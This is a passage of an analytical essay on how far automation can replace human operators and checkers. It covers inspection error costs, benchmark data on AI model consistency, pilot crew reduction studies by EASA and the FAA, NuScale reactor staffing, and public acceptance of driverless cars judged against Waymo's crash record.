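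Many of the people who remain in automated systems are there to notice when something has failed, and for this job a single error rate is not enough. An inspector can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, and the two rarely cost the same. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the probability that a failure has occurred in the first place. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the comparison comes down to:

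*expected loss per check = P × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − P) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm*

P is the probability that a fault is present. Suppose a miss costs $500,000 and a false alarm, which stops the line for a few minutes, costs $1,000. The remaining figures are also invented.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 10% | 2% |
| False alarms when nothing is wrong | 1% | 12% |
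| Expected loss per check, 1 fault in 1,000 | $60 | $130 |
| Expected loss per check, 1 fault in 100 | $510 | $219 |

The machine misses far fewer faults, yet the person is the better choice when faults are rare, because the machine keeps stopping a line that is running normally. When faults are ten times as common, the machine is better. The two are equal at about one fault in 365 checks. A firm could therefore be right to keep a person in one factory and use the machine alone in another with identical equipment.

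P is often the hardest number to obtain. When failures are rare and catastrophic, there are few past cases from which to estimate it, so any estimate is uncertain, and reasonable estimates can differ enough to change whether the calculation favors the person or the machine. Expected value also treats one loss of $500,000 as no worse than 500 losses of $1,000. A firm that could not survive the single large loss has reason to use another rule, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss some alternatives.

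### How reliable AI models are in late 2026

General-purpose models have become accurate enough that a firm might expect the last part of a task to be easy to automate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 of these models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

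The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent on the sixteen-answer measure. The most reliable, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on the sixteen-answer measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points lower than Astra on single tries and 29.4 points lower on the sixteen-answer measure. Two models that look nearly equal in a demonstration can therefore need very different amounts of human checking.

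These error rates don't describe ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and gave the models no tools. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in these groups correctly, which is below the best models' scores on a single try, even though the researchers had already removed questions that most people failed. People did not take the sixteen-answer test.

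In the larger set of candidate questions, people did best on those about pictures and worst on arithmetic and reasoning, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. A firm with visual work may therefore still get better results by having people work alongside a model, even if the model beats them on average.

More computation made the models more reliable, but the size of the gain depended on the kind of work. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. The gains also diminished as effort increased, as in the cost model. On the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash, low effort produced 78 percent of the improvement that high effort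 did. A firm can therefore get near-perfect consistency on some text tasks fairly cheaply, but the same spending does little to improve consistency in reading images.

The remaining errors are hard to predict. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any failure had only one failed variant out of four, and failing one variant was only weakly linked to failing the others. A firm that tests software on a few typical products therefore learns less than it might hope about how the software will handle slightly different ones.

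Software can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39 percent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The entropy calculation depends on people being able to concentrate on what the software has left uncertain, and a confident wrong answer gives them no reason to check. The researchers work at Google and used AI models to grade the answers and classify the mistakes, but OpenAI's models ranked first and second.

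### Whether partial automation will last

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this for firms that each build their own system, but contradict it for shared systems, where firms would fully automate nearly all the visual work.

General-purpose models are shared systems, and they are far larger than the models in the study, the biggest of which had 88 million parameters. The study excluded very large models partly because they would "trivially achieve full automation" on tasks of ordinary complexity. That was reasonable for a study of custom systems, but it means the claim about the long run provides little evidence about tasks that a firm can give to a general-purpose model today.

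Falling prices also weaken the case for partial automation. In the invented example without sharing, the complete system costs $85,000 more than the better one and saves another $24,000 of labour. It becomes the cheaper choice once the price difference has shrunk by about 72 percent. This would take just over five years if both prices fell by 22 percent a year, the rate the study assumes for computing, and about 25 years if they fell by 5 percent a year.

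The calculation may also undervalue the last part of a task. It holds the amount of work fixed, so the most a firm can gain by automating the last step is the pay of the people who do it. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, argues that those people can limit everything else. In this economic model, a task has two steps that are both essential, and machines can replace people within a step but more of one step cannot make up for a lack of the other. A simple case of the formula, with equal weight on the two steps, is:

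*output = 2 ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)*

T₁ is the amount of work done in the automated step and T₂ the amount done in the human step. If both are 1, output is 1. If machines make the automated step ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8. If they make it a thousand times as productive, output is still just under 2, because the human step limits it. Once machines can do that step as well, T₁ and T₂ can both grow and the limit disappears.

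Growiec argues that while one essential step needs people, better machines make their work scarcer and raise their pay, but once machines can do every step, people's share of income falls towards zero. Automating the last step is therefore more attractive than Li and colleagues allow. Their model holds the wage, w, constant, but a rising wage would increase the saving from removing the last people, and the firm would also produce more once those people no longer limited its output.

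The bottleneck is weaker for a single firm than for an economy. A firm that needs more inspectors can usually hire them, and a firm that already sells all it can has no use for more output. The argument applies best where people are slower than the machine and hard to find, as when specialists must approve each result of a fast automated analysis. In such cases, a firm may pay for full automation even though the savings on labour would never cover the cost.

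Growiec's business examples are less convincing than the model. One compares Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which was founded by a team of fifteen. Another contrasts the bookseller Borders, which automated only in part, with Amazon, which Growiec describes as putting a book in a customer's hand "without any human input". But Amazon employs a great many people to pack and deliver its goods. It outgrew Borders while still only partly automated, and it dealt with the bottleneck largely by hiring.

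## Showing that a high-risk system is as safe with fewer people

A bakery can automate a task whenever doing so saves money, but an airline that wants to fly with fewer pilots needs permission because an airliner is a high-risk system, meaning one whose failure can kill or seriously harm people or wrongly take away their rights. Regulators often require an equivalent level of safety, which means the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it would replace. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, set this test for its work on smaller airline crews. EU rules now require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

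The rule is stricter for large aircraft both because they are harder to fly and because they carry more people. In their study of single-pilot operations, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out that a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aircraft. The same accident rate would therefore mean many more deaths.

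Whoever wants to reduce a crew has to prove that the smaller one is as safe. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the existing crew stays, although nobody has to prove that it is safer. This is reasonable when a mistake would kill people, but it can also block an improvement. A regulator may have no evidence that a smaller crew is more dangerous and still be unable to confirm that it is as safe. When failures are rare, that uncertainty can last for decades.

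### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

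*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier figures for product inspection are based on it.

US drivers have recently had roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 60,000 miles a year would take 50 years to drive that far, and a fleet of 5,000 would take one year. One fatal crash along the way would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles. After each major change to the software, the earlier miles may no longer count.

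A car exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a fatal crash rate less than a quarter of the human rate.

Designers of airliner systems must meet a far stricter target, showing that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years to fly that many.

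Engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is unreliable if the failures are not independent, and one programming error could stop both computers at once.

A second pilot doesn't fit easily into this kind of calculation because pilots do many things for each other, and nobody has a reliable failure rate for most of them. Accident records provide partial evidence on one role, taking over from a colleague who falls ill. Rutten and colleagues cite US data from 1980 to 1989 in which pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all of them in aircraft with one pilot.

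The airline and charter records differ sharply, but charter aircraft of the 1980s had much less automation than a modern airliner. Even with 51 successes and no failures in the airline record, the rule of three only excludes failure rates above about 6 percent.

### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller step than removing a pilot altogether. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, working with Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The report's conclusions are their own rather than the agency's.

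Pilots already fly without help for short periods. European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The new arrangement would last much longer. In the study's experiments, the resting pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up, recover and hear a briefing. The autopilot would stay on throughout, and the pilot flying would call the other back if something went wrong or the workload became too high.

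The researchers described how two pilots handle the main situations in a flight, such as an engine failure, a storm or a sick passenger. They then worked through each situation with one pilot asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and equipment failures.

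#### Waking up

People think less clearly just after waking, a state known as sleep inertia, which earlier studies suggest can last up to 35 minutes. A resting pilot woken in an emergency may therefore be of little use at first, when the pilot flying most needs help. Rutten and colleagues advise against letting the woken pilot take the controls or join in decisions straight away, but they doubt that crews would keep to a fixed waiting time in an emergency. Most participants in the failure experiments had trouble doing so, and some thought a fixed wait was unrealistic, especially when the sleeper was the captain.

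In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest and in ordinary two-pilot flight, so the experiment did not find that sleep inertia made them perform worse. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. The experiment also had too few participants to establish that the arrangement was safe. Even if 30 crews had completed it without a failure, a failure rate of nearly 10 percent would still be possible. Crews reported that it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, perhaps partly because the researchers had given them no set procedure for the briefing.

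Some emergencies give a sleeping pilot almost no time to wake. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act effectively for 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask, and the researchers could not say whether this was possible.

#### Noticing that a pilot is ill

Two pilots also watch each other. A 1971 study simulated subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot is impaired without obviously collapsing. Crewmates took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues want any replacement for the second pilot to do about as well.

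They found no device that could. Cameras can track a pilot's blinking and eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may interfere. Heart and brain sensors are intrusive, and pilots would probably reject them. Software could look for odd control inputs, but a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for long stretches of the cruise. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, though a cargo flight may have no cabin crew. If a pilot were equally likely to fall ill at any moment, the crew would discover the illness after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague took in the 1971 study.

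Complete medical incapacitation is rare. The companion report on single-pilot flight gives a rate of up to 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, or 45 per billion. That is still well above the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft systems. But a pilot who falls ill during cruise won't necessarily cause a crash if the autopilot keeps flying and somebody wakes the other pilot.

Fatigue is much more common. Four-fifths of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Pilots were also bored, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. The proposal could therefore make drowsiness more likely while removing the colleague who would notice it.

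Pilots are sometimes impaired under today's arrangement too. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. On average, respondents had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours, though the survey did not define the term, so the figure probably includes much ordinary tiredness. A fair comparison would measure the new system against pilots who are sometimes tired, and the 1971 study cannot provide that comparison.

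#### Checking each other's work

When one pilot makes a decision or enters a setting, the other checks it. During the A350 experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. One error isn't enough to estimate how often lone pilots would make such mistakes, but it shows that a second pilot can help catch them. Almost all the participants worried about the lack of a second pilot's checks.

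Software could check some predictable tasks, such as selecting the right procedure for an engine failure. A decision that depends on the weather, the fuel and a passenger's condition is harder to check automatically. A lone pilot can review such a decision, but may easily repeat the original mistake.

The researchers also raised a problem that better software would not solve. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to a colleague who might still be half asleep.

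#### The conclusion and its limits

Rutten and colleagues found that in some situations during one-pilot cruise "an equivalent level of safety cannot be demonstrated". Their three main concerns were sleep inertia, detecting an incapacitated pilot and the loss of cross-checking. They concluded that, for one-pilot cruise as a whole, equivalence with normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated".

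This finding reflects missing evidence, some of which the manufacturers held. They said that their aircraft would monitor the pilot and support the briefings, but gave the researchers no details of those systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well they would work. EASA also says that the result depends on current cockpit designs and the limits of the research. The study does not show that a future cockpit would fail the test. Even a pass would not have settled whether one pilot could fly from take-off to landing, because this proposal always keeps a second pilot nearby on the aircraft.

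### The price of replacing a pilot

In the study, researchers also expected no economic benefit from one-pilot cruise unless regulators changed the limits on how long crews may work. One-pilot cruise would require new procedures, training and equipment. The equipment would have to detect incapacitation, keep the aircraft safe until somebody took over, limit the workload and bring the waking pilot up to date. The researchers expected the extra training to cost little compared with what airlines already spend on training.

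The manufacturers' supporters had expected a large saving. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported in 2023 that the change would let airlines send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four. Both accounts can be right, depending on the rules for working hours. Long flights carry extra pilots because the law limits how long each pilot can work, so airlines could do without them only if the law allowed longer hours for pilots who slept during the cruise. Rutten and colleagues assumed that it would not, because they found no sign that regulators planned such a change.

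An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that flying with two pilots instead of three saves $3,000 per flight, and the new equipment and training cost $600,000 a year per aircraft. The airline breaks even at 200 flights a year per aircraft. If the regulator demands a better system for detecting incapacitation and the yearly cost doubles, the airline needs 400 flights to break even. If the working-time limits stay as they are, the airline still needs the third pilot and loses money however often the aircraft flies.

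Safety and cost are hard to separate here because the equipment that might satisfy the regulator is most of the expense, and a decision about tired pilots determines whether there are any savings to pay for it. EASA currently plans to consider smaller crews only after new cockpit technology has been shown to help in normal two-pilot flying. That is a sensible way to collect evidence, but airlines would have to buy the equipment while still paying for every pilot. During those years, it would be worth buying only if it made two-pilot flights safer or cheaper.

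### The manufacturers' case and what has happened since

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. They argued that a pilot would sleep better in a proper rest area than in a cockpit seat, and proposed that only pilots who met higher health and experience standards should fly alone. Supporters also hoped to ease a shortage of pilots. An industry source quoted in Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) said an A350 used this way would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that kept working in more situations. Airbus said it was not studying flights with only one pilot from start to finish.

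Better rest is the most interesting of these arguments, because tired pilots are already a danger. If the proposal left both pilots fresher for landing, that might offset some of the risk during the cruise, but Rutten and colleagues could not say whether it would.

EASA has since moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It has shifted part of its work to a "smart cockpit" for two pilots, with tools that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which tests advanced automation, may stay at the research stage for some years. The US pilots' union ALPA still sees pressure for smaller crews.

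AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper on AI to cover advanced automation, including operations in which the person is remote or absent. AVweb's *FAA, EASA to Streamline Advanced Aviation* describes a 2026 agreement between the US and European regulators to speed the introduction of automated cockpit technology. Neither the extended paper nor the agreement permits an airline to fly with one pilot at the controls.

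### Forty years of one-pilot exemptions

Some models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, legally need two pilots, while closely related models can fly with one if they carry extra equipment. In 1984 the FAA applied a more lenient test when it began to exempt some of the two-pilot models. According to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency reasoned that no data specifically showed that one pilot in the lighter models was less safe than two in the heavier ones, and that the exemption would save operators money and provide data for future rules. The FAA ended the exemptions in September 2026.

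EASA asks applicants to show that safety would be maintained, whereas in 1984 the FAA accepted a lack of evidence that safety would fall. When flights are few and accidents are rare, the same record can meet the FAA's standard and fail EASA's.

The FAA withdrew the exemptions over safety concerns and widespread failure to follow their conditions. According to an AI-generated summary published with *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026), Citations flown by one pilot have twice the accident rate of those flown by two. The summary also mentions improper training and falsified records. Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of having one pilot fewer, because badly trained pilots would have more accidents in a crew of any size. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two industry groups asked the agency to release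 its data.

The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, acknowledged in October that the decision had seemed abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026). He also told the industry that extra training and changes to the aircraft might justify a new route to single-pilot flight (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026). The case suggests that a safety argument for a smaller crew must include how operators will train and behave after approval, since the FAA was relying on conditions that many operators did not meet.

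### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors that share a building and a control room, has passed a comparable test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally requires at least four licensed operators for a single working reactor, and its staffing table doesn't cover running more than two reactors from one control room. NuScale first planned to use six operators for twelve reactors. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan with three operators and without the additional engineer who advises the crew at a conventional plant.

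Under NRC guidance, requests for smaller crews are judged by whether the public would be about as safe as under the ordinary staffing rules. NuScale analysed the operators' tasks and then tested three-person crews in demanding scenarios in a control room simulator. The tests measured whether the crews completed the necessary tasks in time, how heavy their workload was, and whether they understood what the reactors were doing.

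Like the airline experiments, those tests could not establish a tiny failure rate on their own. But NuScale's reactors depend much less on their crew. Each reactor sits in a pool of water. If power fails, valves move to their safe positions without electricity, and natural circulation carries heat from the core to the pool. For the accidents that the design must withstand, the safety analysis assumes that the operators do nothing. NuScale therefore had to show that the reactors would stay safe in those accidents without the operators' help, rather than prove that three people would almost never make a mistake. Engineers can study the reactors' safety by testing valves and cooling systems. NuScale also had to show that three people could manage the remaining work.

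In the airline proposal, the second pilot is still one of the main safeguards. If that pilot is removed for two and a half hours, some other system must replace that safeguard, and there must be evidence that it can. NuScale removed much of the need for quick human action before it asked to reduce the crew. Its approval also has limits, since no NuScale plant has yet operated and the evidence about its crews comes from simulators.

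In October 2024, the NRC proposed taking this reasoning further in Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors. Companies would justify their own staffing levels instead of following a fixed table. If a plant could get through an accident without human action, its owner could train and qualify the operators itself, and the NRC would not have to examine and license each one. Even at such a plant, a person would be responsible for monitoring the reactor and able to shut it down.

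## How much safer people want machines to be, and how that changes

The public may want a machine to be safer than the test of equivalent safety requires. Public acceptance, meaning people's willingness to use an automated system or let it operate near them, can therefore come years after a regulator is satisfied, or not at all.

When YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether Britain should allow fully driverless cars on its roads, 20 percent said yes and 62 percent said no. Asked to suppose the cars were legal, 23 percent of the same people were willing to ride in one and 68 percent were unwilling. People who refuse to ride only deprive a taxi company of their own business, but if enough people oppose allowing the cars, they can keep them off the road for everyone.

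### Choice, dread, familiarity and control

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people accept in return for a technology's benefits. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* compared deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, hunting and using electric power. Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those that others impose on them, if the benefits are similar. This method assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with, but they may be unaware of a risk or have no alternative.

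In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. They would tolerate more risk from an activity if it was voluntary, familiar and under their own control, and less if they dreaded the way it could kill. The sample was small and came largely from one civic organisation, but later researchers have built on the same list of characteristics.

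Each of them applies when a machine is in charge. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian does not choose to cross the road in front of one. If Starr was right, people should be more wary as pedestrians than as passengers. For *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in early 2026 and found little difference. About 25 percent would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 22 percent walking or cycling near one, and 25 percent driving alongside one. Comfort is only a rough guide to how much risk people would tolerate, so this doesn't refute Starr, but it suggests that choice matters less here than his factor of a thousand would imply.

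People most dread accidents that kill many at once, which makes them less willing to accept pilotless airliners. This dread may also make them less willing to accept driverless cars, because a programming error could affect a whole fleet on the same day, while a drunk driver endangers only the people nearby. As for familiarity, only 7 percent of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey had ridden in a self-driving car.

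The role of control is harder to interpret. Bus and airline passengers have none, and few object. But a human driver shares the danger, and a passenger can ask a taxi driver to slow down. Batur and Pendyala found that 74 percent of Americans want to be able to take over a self-driving car if something goes wrong. That option could make people feel safer even if using it made a crash more likely.

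### Four to five times as safe

These characteristics suggest that people will hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers, but not how much higher. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, estimated the difference in South Korea and China. Interviewers approached about a thousand people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned each to consider either human-driven or self-driving cars. They did not ask how many times safer a machine should be, since most people would have to make up a number.

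Each participant saw a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and chose among "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. As the risk rose, the share of people accepting it fell in a regular way, which they described with a formula of this form:

*share accepting = a − b × log(risk)*

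The constants a and b come from the answers. With one such line for each kind of car, the researchers could calculate the risk that a given share of participants would accept. Half of the Korean participants would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but only one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. The first risk is about 4.5 times the second. Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation for shares from 30 to 80 percent and averaged the results.

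| Harm from a crash | Safety ratio wanted in South Korea | Safety ratio wanted in China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

They summarise the figures for deaths by saying that people demand self-driving cars be four to five times as safe, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths.

The ratio is more believable than the risk levels behind it. South Korea's rate of road deaths was about eight times what half of the participants said they would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times. People in both countries still travel by road. Participants may have had trouble telling very small probabilities apart, or may have named the risk they would like to face rather than the most they would accept. If these problems affected both groups equally, they would partly cancel out in the ratio.

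#### Trust and fear at equal safety

Liu and colleagues then examined why people judge the two kinds of driver differently. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car. In both cases, they told the students that the driver or car was as safe as human drivers are on average. The students rated their trust, their fear and dread, and how acceptable they found the risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 6.4 for the human driver and 5.4 for the car, acceptance of the risk averaged 5.4 and 4.7, and fear and dread averaged 4.0 and 6.3.

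A mediation analysis estimated how much of the difference in acceptance came through trust and how much through fear and dread. Lower trust accounted for about 0.5 points of the difference, while the effect through fear and dread was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A second experiment with 273 Korean students found the same pattern for accepting the risk. But for their stated willingness to ride, fear and dread mattered about three times as much as trust.

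So a person might accept that a self-driving taxi is a reasonable risk and still be too frightened to get in. The analysis does not show that raising trust would raise acceptance, because the students answered all the questions at the same time, and some other attitude could have affected every answer. Lower trust may also mean that the students did not believe the car was as safe as the text claimed. If so, a company's problem would be more about proving that the car is safe than about people's values.

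In a final experiment, the researchers told 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. Trust and acceptance of the risk then roughly matched the earlier ratings for a human-driven taxi. Willingness to ride was slightly lower, at 5.6 against 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear and dread were clearly higher, at 5.4 against 3.5. This supports the finding that a fivefold improvement is enough for many people. However, the researchers did not test a car two or three times as safe, which might have been accepted nearly as well.

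Waiting for such a large improvement could lead to more deaths. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, who compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than average human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them early could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, partly because the cars would improve with experience. Liu and colleagues reply that early crashes could put people off the cars altogether, which would also mean more deaths. They don't propose their ratio as a rule for regulators to adopt now.

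### The trouble with an average driver

Kalra and Groves measured safety against the average driver, as regulators and companies often do. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, instead asked US drivers to rate their own safety and say how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would feel reasonably safe in it, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. Most rated themselves safer than average, and most wanted the car to be safer than they believed themselves to be.

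Some of these drivers must be overrating themselves, but a majority really can be safer than average if a minority causes a large share of the crashes. Suppose 90 drivers each have a crash risk of 1 unit a year, and 10 reckless or drunk drivers each have a risk of 11. The average is 2. Replacing all 100 drivers with a machine of average safety would leave the number of crashes unchanged, but the machine would be twice as dangerous as each of the 90 safer drivers, so it is reasonable for a careful driver to refuse it.

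This could account for part of the demand for a machine four to five times as safe, since in the invented example a machine would need to be twice as safe as the average just to match most drivers. It can't account for all of the demand, because the students in the taxi experiments were comparing the car with a taxi driver, not with themselves.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, has published enough data to compare with these demands. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of five metropolitan areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

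| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Involving Waymo cars | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 5.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 |

Waymo rounds the ratio for serious crashes up to "20x fewer". That ratio is based on only three crashes, and chance could easily produce three if the true average were anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo's cars could therefore be between about 7 and 90 times as safe. Even the low end is better than the fourfold or fivefold improvement participants wanted.

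The figure for injuries depends more on how Waymo estimates human crashes. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the company raises the human total to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported nationally. Without this correction, its cars would appear about 3.8 times as safe as human drivers. That is still above the 2.4 that Chinese participants wanted for injuries, but just below the 4.0 that Korean participants wanted. The company makes no such correction for serious injuries, which may understate its cars' safety advantage. But it classes a crash's severity as unknown when it can't obtain a police report in time, so its own total could be missing a few serious crashes.

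The comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a sober, careful driver would do better than the benchmark. But in the invented example such a driver was only twice as safe as the average, and Waymo's lead is larger than that in every row of the table.

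The evidence is weakest on deaths, where people want the biggest improvement. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars were five times as safe as human drivers on this measure, and that is more than five times the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so another driver's mistake could end a run of miles without a fatal crash at any time.

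### What people think of self-driving cars

For the cities and types of crash it covers, Waymo's record roughly meets or exceeds the level of safety Liu and colleagues' participants asked for. If a good record were enough to reassure people, those living in these cities should feel safe around the cars. Los Angeles is a useful test of this. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 67 million miles there without being in a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance.

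MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents that ended in May. Only 9 percent considered driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. Five percent had used one in the previous year, compared with 28 percent who had used an ordinary ride-hailing service such as Uber. The survey's organisers could not tell whether residents distrusted the cars or how other drivers would behave around them. Waymo's data gives some reason to worry about other drivers. Nearly half of the injury crashes involving its cars were front-to-rear collisions. Its cars had only 48 percent fewer of these than human drivers would have had, compared with 96 percent fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections.

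Many residents also saw an advantage in having no driver. In the survey, 21 percent of women rated driverless taxis safe from harassment and crime, compared with 13 percent for ride-hailing with a driver. A driver who makes a journey feel safer in one respect can therefore also make it feel less safe from harassment and crime.

#### The AAA surveys

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, has asked US drivers almost every year since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

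| Survey | Drivers who were afraid |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The figures up to early 2017 come from Digital Trends, and those for the next two surveys come from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Digital Trends also gives 73 percent for late 2017, but this is probably a mistake, because Korosec's *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* reported in January 2018 that fear had begun to wane. The 2019 figure comes from Insurance Journal's *Most Americans Continue to Be Very Afraid of Self-Driving Cars*, and the last two come from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

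Fear of self-driving cars fell by 14 percentage points in nine years, but not steadily. It rose by 10 points in a few months after several fatal crashes in early 2018, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and by 13 points between 2022 and 2023. A typical survey round includes only about a thousand drivers, so a change of three or four points may be due to chance. Active trust is much rarer than the absence of fear. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 percent of drivers said in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year earlier.

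#### People who have ridden in one

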